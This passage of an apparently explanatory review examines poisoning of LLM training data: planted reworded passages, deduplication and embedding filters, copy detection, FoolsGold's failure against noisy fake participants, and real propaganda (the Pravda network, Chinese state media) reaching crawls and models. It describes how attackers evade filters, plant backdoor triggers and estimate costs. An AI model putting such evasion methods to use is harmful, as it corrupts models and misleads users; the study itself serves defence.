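The attack was almost six times as successful with reworded passages as with identical ones, which suggests the model can partly discount copies. But with identical passages, the model still failed to give the correct answer 83.6% of the time, mostly because it declined to answer or gave a third answer. Identical copies would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to keep people from getting the right answer.

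The attack accounts for only part of that 83.6%. On the benchmark's full set of 2,982 questions, the same model answered only 44% to 47% correctly with no planted passages, and 19% with six reworded ones. The scoring was also strict, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong.

The 4.0% seems to conflict with the results of Schuster and colleagues, where repeating a claim once in identical words was enough to change models' answers. The most likely explanation is that the two studies allowed different answers. Schuster and colleagues' models had to pick one of two, so any loss of confidence in the government's answer became support for the other. Lee and Kim's model could decline or say something else, and usually did. Neither team tested this explanation, and Lee and Kim compared identical with reworded passages on only one model.

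All of these experiments put the competing documents into a prompt, so their results are a poor guide to training. A model can in principle compare passages that appear together in its prompt, but in pretraining, copies of a claim may be billions of tokens apart. Each copy changes the model's parameters slightly, and no step checks whether an earlier document made the same claim. A model that has learned to disregard a repeated table in its prompt could still absorb a falsehood from 500 pages in its training corpus. The filters that clean the corpus would have to do most of the discounting.

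### What duplicate filters catch

Results about filters transfer to training data more easily than results about models, because a filter works the same way however the text will be used. Lee and Kim tested a filter that measures word overlap, a method corpus builders use to find near-duplicates. With the threshold at 0.60, it caught every group of identical passages but no group of reworded ones, which overlapped by only 0.27 on average.

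The obvious improvement is to compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lee and Kim tried this at three similarity thresholds and also measured how often it flagged pairs of honest passages on the same topic.

| Similarity needed to flag | Identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
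|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Because planted text is rare, the middle row is a worse compromise than it looks. Suppose a collection contains 100 planted groups and 10,000 pairs of honest passages on shared topics. At 0.95, the filter catches 86 of the groups and wrongly flags 180 honest pairs. At 0.90, it catches 99 groups and wrongly flags 1,210 honest pairs. A web corpus would contain far more honest pairs for each planted group than this example does.

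Duplicate removal works well against attackers who reuse the same item. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested it on a system that looks up images with their captions. The defence computed a digital fingerprint of each image and removed duplicates. When an attack used the same image several times for each question, only one copy remained, and the attack became much less effective. The defence had no effect on an attack that used varied images, because no two fingerprints matched.

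Rewriting an article now costs very little, and detectors have trouble recognising rewritten copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a text-similarity detector never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. In tests on real news articles, successfully removing copies protected Llama 3.2 the most against copied lies, but it also lowered the share of true claims the model accepted by 10 points, because repetition had made the model more likely to accept those too. Removal helped Gemini Flash least, since that model usually accepted a claim after a single report.

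Ordinary corpora keep many copies too. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) explains that developers can remove duplicate documents, paragraphs or sentences. A filter that compares whole documents can miss a quotation repeated in different documents. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted how often sentences from six novels appeared in two open corpora. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and about ten times in the Pile. One from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile.

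Across 747 sentences, the counts in the two corpora had a correlation of only 0.15, so the number of copies of a passage that reach a model depends heavily on which corpus its developer used. Nobody planted the *Moby Dick* passages as an attack, but a false claim inside many otherwise different pages could survive in the same way.

The remaining filters are unlikely to catch what duplicate removal misses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran the quality classifier behind the DCLM corpus on text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect. The classifier passed 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. For three published sets of poisoned data, the share that survived filtering was within 6.4 percentage points of the share for the equivalent clean text. One filter slightly penalised a rare trigger phrase, but published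 pipelines don't use that filter.

### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers dealt with copied claims well before chatbots, because they wanted to merge facts from websites that often copied one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) found that shared mistakes are a better sign of copying than similarity alone. Two independent sources often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake, because honest mistakes tend to differ.

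Suppose each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, each question has $n$ possible wrong answers, and a copier takes a fraction $c$ of its answers from the other source. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one copies from the other, the probability is $\varepsilon c+(1-c)\varepsilon^2/n$. A shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by

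$$\frac{\varepsilon c+(1-c)\,\varepsilon^2/n}{\varepsilon^2/n}=\frac{cn}{\varepsilon}+1-c.$$

With the values that Dong and colleagues used for online bookshops ($\varepsilon=0.2$, $n=100$ and $c=0.8$), a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, so it takes 33 shared correct answers to raise the odds as much as one shared mistake. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

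In a worked example from *Data Fusion* (2015), by the same authors, two sources agree on the employers of three researchers and disagree on two others. All three shared answers are correct, and the method gives a 92% chance that these two sources are independent. The other three sources share false answers because two of them copied the third. A plain vote among all five sources gets three of the five employers wrong.

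Finding copiers requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who copied. The method therefore starts with a guess and alternates between the two problems until the results settle. It reduces a copier's vote rather than discarding it, because the copier may have found some answers independently. With $c=0.8$, a source that copies from one other counts as a fifth of a vote. If the method identified ten of the laptop's eleven names as copiers of the first, their eleven votes would shrink to three, and the ten honest nodes would win.

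Dong and colleagues tried discounting copiers on data from 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books, often incorrectly. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting got 71% right, and discounting copiers raised that to 83%. Also accounting for each shop's accuracy gave 87%, and allowing for similar spellings gave 89%.

Weighting the shops by accuracy without looking for copiers also helped, reaching 79%. But in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, it did worse than plain voting. Sources that copy one another agree, so the group looks accurate and gains weight. A reputation system that ignores copying can therefore strengthen a Sybil attack.

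The researchers also simulated attackers trying to replace a true answer with a false one, against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. A thousand fakes that copied everything from one bad source failed. When the fakes copied 80% of their other answers and picked the rest at random, about 500 were enough. When they copied only half, six were enough, because their many disagreements made them look independent. If the fakes copied 80% of their answers from a source that was otherwise perfectly accurate, four could overturn one answer, but overturning five answers took more than 700 fakes.

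The method is harder to apply to web text. Bookshops fill in the same fields for the same books, so a program can line up their entries and count the mistakes they share. Two news sites may have only one claim in common, worded differently, and whether that claim is true may be the question at issue. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) presents faster ways to compare large numbers of sources, but they are also for structured data like the bookshops' listings.

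### When honest hospitals look like the fakes

Federated learning lets phones, hospitals or other participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a server, which averages the updates. This setup is much closer to Douceur's network than a web crawl is, because participants have accounts and each account contributes a share of the average.

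*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that two fake participants can be enough to corrupt a model. Ten honest participants, each with images of only one digit, trained a model to read handwritten digits. Adding one fake participant, whose images of 1s were labeled as 7s, made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two fakes raised this to 96.2%, because they outweighed the only honest participant with images of 1s.

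The FoolsGold defence looks for participants whose updates are too alike. It adds up each participant's updates over time and measures the angle between every pair of totals. The smaller the angle between a participant's total and another's, the less weight that participant's updates get. The server doesn't have to guess how many attackers there are, and a larger group of fake participants is easier to spot. FoolsGold still worked when 990 fakes joined ten honest participants.

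FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because it looks for participants whose updates resemble each other. In one such test on network intrusion records, it penalised an honest participant for seeming to collude with the attacker. Fung and colleagues knew that an attacker could make the fakes' updates less alike, but argued that this would also make the attack less effective.

A recent test on hospital data gave evidence against that argument. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, divided 546,028 real admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They scored the model by the chance that it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With FoolsGold and no attack,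 the model scored 0.889.

Fifteen fake hospitals then joined, making up 60% of the participants, and all sent the same random update. FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack, and the model scored 0.888. When the researchers added separate random noise to each fake's update, five fakes, a third of the participants, were enough to lower the score to 0.464.

The noise had made the fakes' updates less similar to one another than the honest hospitals' updates, which pointed in similar directions because those hospitals were all learning from the same kind of patients. FoolsGold therefore treated the honest hospitals as the fakes. The actual fakes had about a third of the total weight when they joined in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

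FoolsGold still worked when the noise was smaller. It also withstood fake participants that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, even when they made up half of all participants. The successful attack aimed only to ruin the model, for which random noise is enough, while Fung and colleagues had designed FoolsGold for attackers with a particular target. But Tertulino and colleagues found that each defence of this sort failed against some strategy, so an attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose a strategy that defeats it.

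The computation required is another obstacle to using the idea on the web. FoolsGold compares every pair of participants, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies this as a limit on how many participants it can handle. Ten hospitals would require 45 comparisons, while the 33.6 million domains in one month's Common Crawl would require more than 560 trillion.

Honest sources that report the same fact also look alike, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. The hospitals resembled one another because they had similar patients. Lee and Kim's filter flagged honest passages because they covered the same topic, and Llama 3.2 lost true claims along with false ones because honest outlets repeat each other. Dong and colleagues partly avoided the problem by looking at shared mistakes, but that requires some way to identify the mistakes. Fake sources under common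 control can also avoid copying by each publishing a separately written account, which is why colluding sources escaped the tests for dependence in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*.

Suppose 300 newspapers each send a reporter to an earthquake, and one person posts 300 reworded denials of it on 300 new sites. A filter strict enough to merge the denials into one document will probably merge the newspapers' reports too. The corpus then contains one document on each side, so the 300 reporters count no more than the one person.

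## What has been found in real web crawls and models

Planted text can change a chatbot's answers only if a crawler saves the page, the developer's filters keep it, and training on it has an effect that survives fine-tuning. The experiments on poisoned corpora skip the first two steps because the researchers insert the text themselves. Studies of real propaganda start with text published on the web, and most can follow it through only one or two of these steps.

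### The Pravda network reaches the crawl

In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 coordinated websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) recounts that later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. They concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers, a tactic now known as LLM (large language model) grooming. The network looks more like a Sybil attack than any other campaign that researchers have described.

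DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) measured how much of the network's English-language site had reached Common Crawl. DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study found 37 articles in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Although the site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to fetch, it grew much faster than the archived part of it.

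All 40,000 pages come from one domain in the Pravda network. Spread evenly over a year of monthly crawls, that is about 3,300 pages per crawl, while the average domain supplies about 60. The increase therefore came from the crawler collecting more pages from one domain, and the network's other domains added nothing to the count. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had come to treat the domain as more valuable. Links to Pravda domains on Wikipedia and X had been multiplying, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025).

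It is hard to say whether 40,000 Pravda pages is a lot. Even if a single crawl of 2.1 billion pages had contained all of them, they would have made up about one page in 50,000. They are 160 times as many as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but the Pravda network spreads claims, which have to compete with honest pages. The pages also have to pass filters before they are used in training. If they survived at the average rate for the Olmo 3 corpus, about one in eighty, some 500 would remain.

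DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from the Pravda network's pages. Its method needs a large model that hasn't been turned into an assistant, and developers release few of those. The one it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data that ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab therefore has evidence only that the network's pages were in the crawl. Its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data rests on other sources.

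### What Llama could recite

The base version of Llama continues any text it receives. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama produced |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No useful test, because most pages are newer than the model |
| Reliable Russian News (RRN) | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing recognisable |
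| An RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without any article text | Nothing recognisable |
| A press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | The release, almost word for word |

RRN belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. DFRLab takes its result as proof that a page in Common Crawl won't necessarily end up in a model's training data. That is true in general, since filters remove most pages, but the test can't show that they removed RRN's. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appeared in it many times. Llama might have been trained on thousands of different RRN articles, once each, and become slightly more likely to endorse their claims without being able to reproduce any of the articles.

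There were 17 copies of the RT article. Removing duplicates should have left only one, but some developers deduplicate each crawl separately, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus again each time the crawler returns. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in the FineWeb corpora, which are deduplicated this way. Removing duplicates across crawls as well would have left 58 million. Each article therefore appeared about twice on average, without its publisher having to open a second site. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the 17 RT copies Llama was trained on.

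Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other brands. Their sites use a script to load each article in the browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so the copies that DFRLab checked contained no articles. Graf and colleagues found that crawls miss advertising for much the same reason. They examined more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text adverts.

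The same Chinese sites also carry press releases, which load as ordinary text. Llama could complete one of them, a March 2023 release from CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War. Press releases are meant to be republished, so Llama may well have learned this one from another site. Llama also reproduced phone numbers from announcements connected with the firms.

Both political texts that Llama recited came from state broadcasters publishing under their own names, which shows that an ordinary state media article can get into a model's weights without any fake identities. Two texts are far too few to conclude that open propaganda gets into models more easily than disguised propaganda, especially as the disguised material in the test was either unreadable or possibly never repeated.

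### Between the crawl and the corpus

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion non-English Common Crawl documents for 306 Pravda network domains and found nearly two million matches from 2024 alone. Nemotron, a curated dataset from Nvidia, also contained documents from these domains, with 21,998 in its high-quality part (30 per million) and 6,920 in its low-quality part (two per million).

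There is good reason to doubt the list, because it matched 3,783 documents from 2013, a decade before the network's English site began to grow, and two thirds of all its matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. A Slovak daily and a leading Ukrainian news site have long had *Pravda* ("truth") in their names. If the list included them, that would help explain why the matched documents did well under a quality filter. Brandizzi's own analysis classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, or about 53,000 of those from 2024 if the same share applies to that year.

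If a developer used the list as a blocklist, a mistake of this kind could remove a large body of honest reporting on the war and leave the remaining propaganda with a larger share of the data.

At least one developer has deliberately removed the Pravda network from its training data. Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian company that trained a model for 34 European languages, blocked the Pravda domains and the Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. They still found strongly anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and dropped every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the filter selected documents by topic, it would also have removed an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war.

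Blocking sites by name wasn't enough because the text had spread to others. *SWARM* (2026) found the same problem in search results. Trained coders read 2,183 results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of them because mainstream sites carried such material too. Having language models judge the content worked better, but even the best model made many mistakes, and smaller ones tended to mistake writing about a narrative for agreement with it.

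### How many comments would get through

Nobody has traced a real comment campaign into a corpus, so the best available figure is an estimate. Graf and colleagues calculated it by taking 181,857 pages from one recent crawl and multiplying three rates.

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

The first is the share of pages with comments, 3.4%. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the main text, 71.9%. The third is the share of the remaining pages that passed three filters, 5.5%. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English test, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier.

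The product is about 0.13% of crawled pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx 190{,}000$$

pages. This assumes an attacker who picks pages at random, although 96.6% of them have no comments. For one who tries only pages with comments, the first rate drops out and the number falls to about 6,300.

The estimate also makes the task look easier than it is by treating every page that has comments as open to new ones. In a larger count of pages with comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. Many sites also have moderators or spam protection, which can't be seen in a saved copy of a page. The crawler also has to return after the comment is posted.

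The team simulated the comments in saved pages, ran those pages through the Olmo 3 pipeline, and tested posting only on its own private sites. The 190,000 figure therefore describes what a filter would do with comments that had already appeared, not how many would appear.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but a backdoor's trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, and the combination of a trigger and gibberish in 1.2%. Rewriting would disable most of the documents behind the 250-document result but leave about two thirds of the plain falsehoods in place.

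### Chinese state media, from corpus to answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of real influence, in this case by Chinese state media. Its six studies together cover the path from the training corpus to the answers people receive. Each study uses different models or data, however, so the full path has to be inferred by combining their results.

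The researchers started with what they call state-coordinated media, which consists of 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences in its 189 million Chinese documents with those in the state articles and found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, and close to the average for football and the weather.

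Although CulturaX had already been deduplicated, about 730,000 state articles still matched more than four times as many documents in it, which suggests that much of the text survived as partial or altered copies. An overlap doesn't show which document was copied from the other, or whether both drew on a third source. But the most political subjects had the highest rates of overlap, as one would expect if official scripts were the source.

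The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words. Claude and GPT models completed 3% to almost 10% of them nearly correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is decent evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though it can't show which sites they came from.

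In the third study, researchers trained Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, on extra Chinese text. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news on similar subjects from state-controlled outlets, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but it was weaker. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

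The effect survived fine-tuning on English instructions, whereas the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared. One likely reason is that Graf and colleagues' planted text was more diluted, making up at most one token in a thousand of a full pretraining run. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, on the state articles in one block just before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that text probably has more influence when it comes late in training, and they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism rather than a copy of how companies train models.

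The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. If Chinese state media had shaped these models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in both languages, with the answers translated to hide the original language. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers, the difference between languages was larger for bigger models, with the Chinese-language answer picked 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

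The fifth study repeated this with questions real people had asked, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The result was similar, so the pattern doesn't depend on questions researchers wrote to provoke it.

The last study compared 37 countries. To connect a language with one government, the team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the official language and in English, and had a language model judge which answers were more favourable to the country and its leaders. Answers in the official language tended to be more favourable than those in English in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answers in the official language were slightly more critical.

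This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the cause isn't just that some languages produce warmer answers. It also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. Their companion site repeats the comparison with newer models.

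A government that scripts the news usually censors it as well. Censorship removes critical pages, which shifts the balance of the corpus just as planted pages do. The 37-country comparison can't separate the two effects. The Llama experiment can, because it only added text, but it covers one country and an old model.

### One script in many newspapers

In CulturaX, 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, and the rest of the text had spread to other sites. Li and colleagues identified state media by web address and found that it supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but the eightfold gap between their overall estimates suggests that counting official domains misses most of the official text.

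One author ends up with millions of documents under thousands of names, as in a Sybil attack, but the newspapers that print the scripts are real organisations with their own staff. Each would pass an identity check and would keep its vote under a rule of one vote per publisher. In Douceur's terms they are separate entities directed by one party, at least on the days when they run a script. This is closer to ordering voters how to vote than to inventing voters, so Douceur's conditions for keeping out fake identities do not prevent it.

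Some of the people who repost the articles may be paid, some may agree with what they read, and some probably just need content for a website. Goldman's test for blind copying applies to them better than any test of identity.

The Pravda network fits the Sybil model better, because investigators had to uncover the links between its sites. RT does not fit the model, because it is one broadcaster with one well-known name, but its article still got into Llama.

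Disguising the publisher helps mainly against blocklists, since the training text usually leaves out the publisher's name anyway. A developer can block RT immediately, but can't block a new Pravda domain until somebody discovers it. However, declared outlets seem to supply many more pages. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, about 200 times the number that DFRLab found from the English Pravda site. The larger figure covers 12 years and includes repeat visits by the crawler, but it counts only pages that had passed FineWeb's filters. For Russian state influence on English-language models, the declared outlets are probably the bigger concern.

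### Flooding or missing sources

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said that leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to the network's articles reaching the training data. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so auditing the answers alone can't show whether a model learned a claim in training or had just looked it up.

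Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted both the figure and the explanation. They complained that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had lumped together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, run from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8%, or 34 answers, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

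The 34 answers came from narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites, including some about laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources haven't covered. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds little except the propaganda. On this view, the remedy is more good journalism, and talk of grooming exaggerates the Kremlin's power, an exaggeration the Kremlin welcomes.

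The criticism of NewsGuard seems fair, but the argument against grooming is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But under frequency matching, 250 planted documents that would far outnumber ten honest pages would get only about 2% of the probability against 10,000 honest pages. Successful grooming would therefore produce citations mainly on obscure questions, as would a data void, so the test can't distinguish between them. The test is also weak evidence about training, because all four chatbots could search the web.

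Others have replied that the two explanations are compatible. Ridl, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the data-void findings don't contradict the trend NewsGuard described, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) treats data voids as what groomers target. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that people can create voids artificially.

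Inventing an event is the easiest way to create a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state-aligned sites said Russia had captured. GDI found no mainstream coverage of the capture, because it hadn't happened. Journalists seldom report that nothing has happened in a particular village, so a fabricated story has no competing coverage at first. The attacker doesn't need many sites or names until somebody publishes a correction.

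GDI wrote a set of questions on subjects like this and tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on them. Both repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, from confirming the capture to finding no evidence of it.

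These audits' figures differ widely because their questions differed. Demos, a British think tank, got a figure of about one in six from 3,000 answers by five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). It asked about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. None of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda, and the GDI figure is a worst case.

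GDI also tested a list of 191 excluded sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but if the result holds up, excluding known sites does little good when the same story is available elsewhere and nobody has published a better one.

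The best evidence on missing sources in training data comes from Li and colleagues' count of state media in FineWeb, which separates outlets whose governments control the editorial line from independent ones such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

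| Outlets | Share of all English pages, 2013 | Share of all English pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets barely grew, while the independent ones almost vanished. Li and colleagues date most of the collapse to late 2024 and attribute it to publishers blocking crawlers. Controlled pages had increased earlier, in 2016, so flooding did play a part then. The exact percentages depend on labels from 2025, which class Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

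Newspapers and other sites can fill some of the gap left by public broadcasters, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking across the news media may skew corpora toward low-quality or polarised sites. Publishers have good reasons to keep their work out of a company's training data, but blocking has the same effect on the count as an attacker deleting the pages.

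State media's share is largest in languages with few pages. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition, and controlled outlets account for 58.5% of those, or about one Uyghur page in ten. The same calculation gives about one page in twenty-one for Belarusian. Waight and colleagues expect state influence on models to be strongest in languages where one government produces much of the text and few people elsewhere write in them.

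## Charging for identities and tying text to people

The campaigns that reached real web crawls paid very little for each page and each name. Two long-standing defences against Sybil attacks would raise that price. Proof of cost requires each identity or message to use up something scarce, such as money or computing time. Identity binding ties an online identity to one person, organisation or device through a trusted issuer. Engineers developed both for email and online accounts, but web text differs from those in ways that mostly favour the attacker.

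### Postage for email

Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should have to do a calculation for each email. It calculates a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address, and attaches the answer to the email. The recipient's mail program discards the message if the answer is wrong or out of date. The answer must be moderately hard to calculate but easy to check. Calculating a thousand answers must also take about a thousand times as long as calculating one, so that bulk senders can't reduce the work per message.

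Their simplest example uses square roots. Given a large prime $p$ and a number $x$ derived from the message, the sender has to find $y$ such that

$$y^2\equiv x \pmod p,$$

which means that $y^2$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $p$ is 1,024 bits long, finding $y$ takes about a thousand multiplications, and checking it takes one.

Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash puzzle much like Douceur's, but the puzzle includes the recipient's address, so a spammer has to solve a separate one for each inbox.

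This approach works only if the puzzle is hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, looked for that level of difficulty using figures from that year. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which they had to exempt. A spammer spent about $1 a day to run a machine and might want to make $1 in profit from it. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, so bringing in $2 a day would take 2,000 emails. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds.

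That limit is 33 times what the average honest machine sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the available puzzles that depended least on hardware ran four times faster on the best machines than on the worst, which cut the margin to about eight times.

Many spammers hijack other people's machines. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes per email, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. That limit is only about four times the average for honest senders.

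Honest people also vary in how much email they send, and many send a batch at once after switching on a computer. Laurie and Clayton checked hourly email counts in the logs of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. They found that the looser limit would have hindered 5% of legitimate senders and the stricter one 13%. According to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

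Most of the proposed fixes exempt honest senders from proof of work. Dwork and Naor had already let people accept mail without it from a list of frequent correspondents. Their scheme also gave trusted agents a mathematical shortcut so that, for a fee, they could do the computation for approved bulk mail, such as a conference announcement. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter suspects. CircleID describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine proof of work with a record of each machine's past behaviour.

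Adam Back replied to Laurie and Clayton on a cryptography mailing list that he didn't require Hashcash on incoming mail and used it only to stop spam filters from discarding good messages. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, responded that such additions bring a lot of complexity and that proof of work can't be a complete solution. The additions all require some way to tell honest senders from spammers, which is the problem proof of work was supposed to avoid.

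### A dollar a page

An author could calculate a stamp from a web page's text, address and date and put it in the page's code. A crawler could check it with a single hash. Text extraction would probably remove the stamp, so the corpus builder would have to check it before extraction and record the result. Deciding how much computation a stamp should require is harder than any of these steps.

At a hypothetical price of $1 per document, the 250 planted documents that were enough for a simple backdoor would cost $250, while an honest archive with 50,000 pages would cost $50,000. A higher price would raise both costs proportionally.

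Email was a much easier case, because spammers send far more than honest people do. Hijacked machines at the British internet provider sent an average of 21,000 emails a day, 350 times as many as a legitimate sender's machine, and Laurie and Clayton still couldn't find a workable amount of computation to require per email. The backdoor attacker needs only 250 documents, one two-hundredth of the number in the archive. At the stricter rate of nearly six minutes of computing time per document, one machine could do the computation for all 250 in a day, but would need 200 days for the archive.

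The attacker might also pay for pages that never reach the corpus. If one page in eighty survived, as in the Olmo 3 corpus, the attacker would need to post 20,000 pages, at a cost of $20,000, to get 250 through. But some developers publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run them on a text before posting it. Such an attacker would pay only for pages likely to pass.

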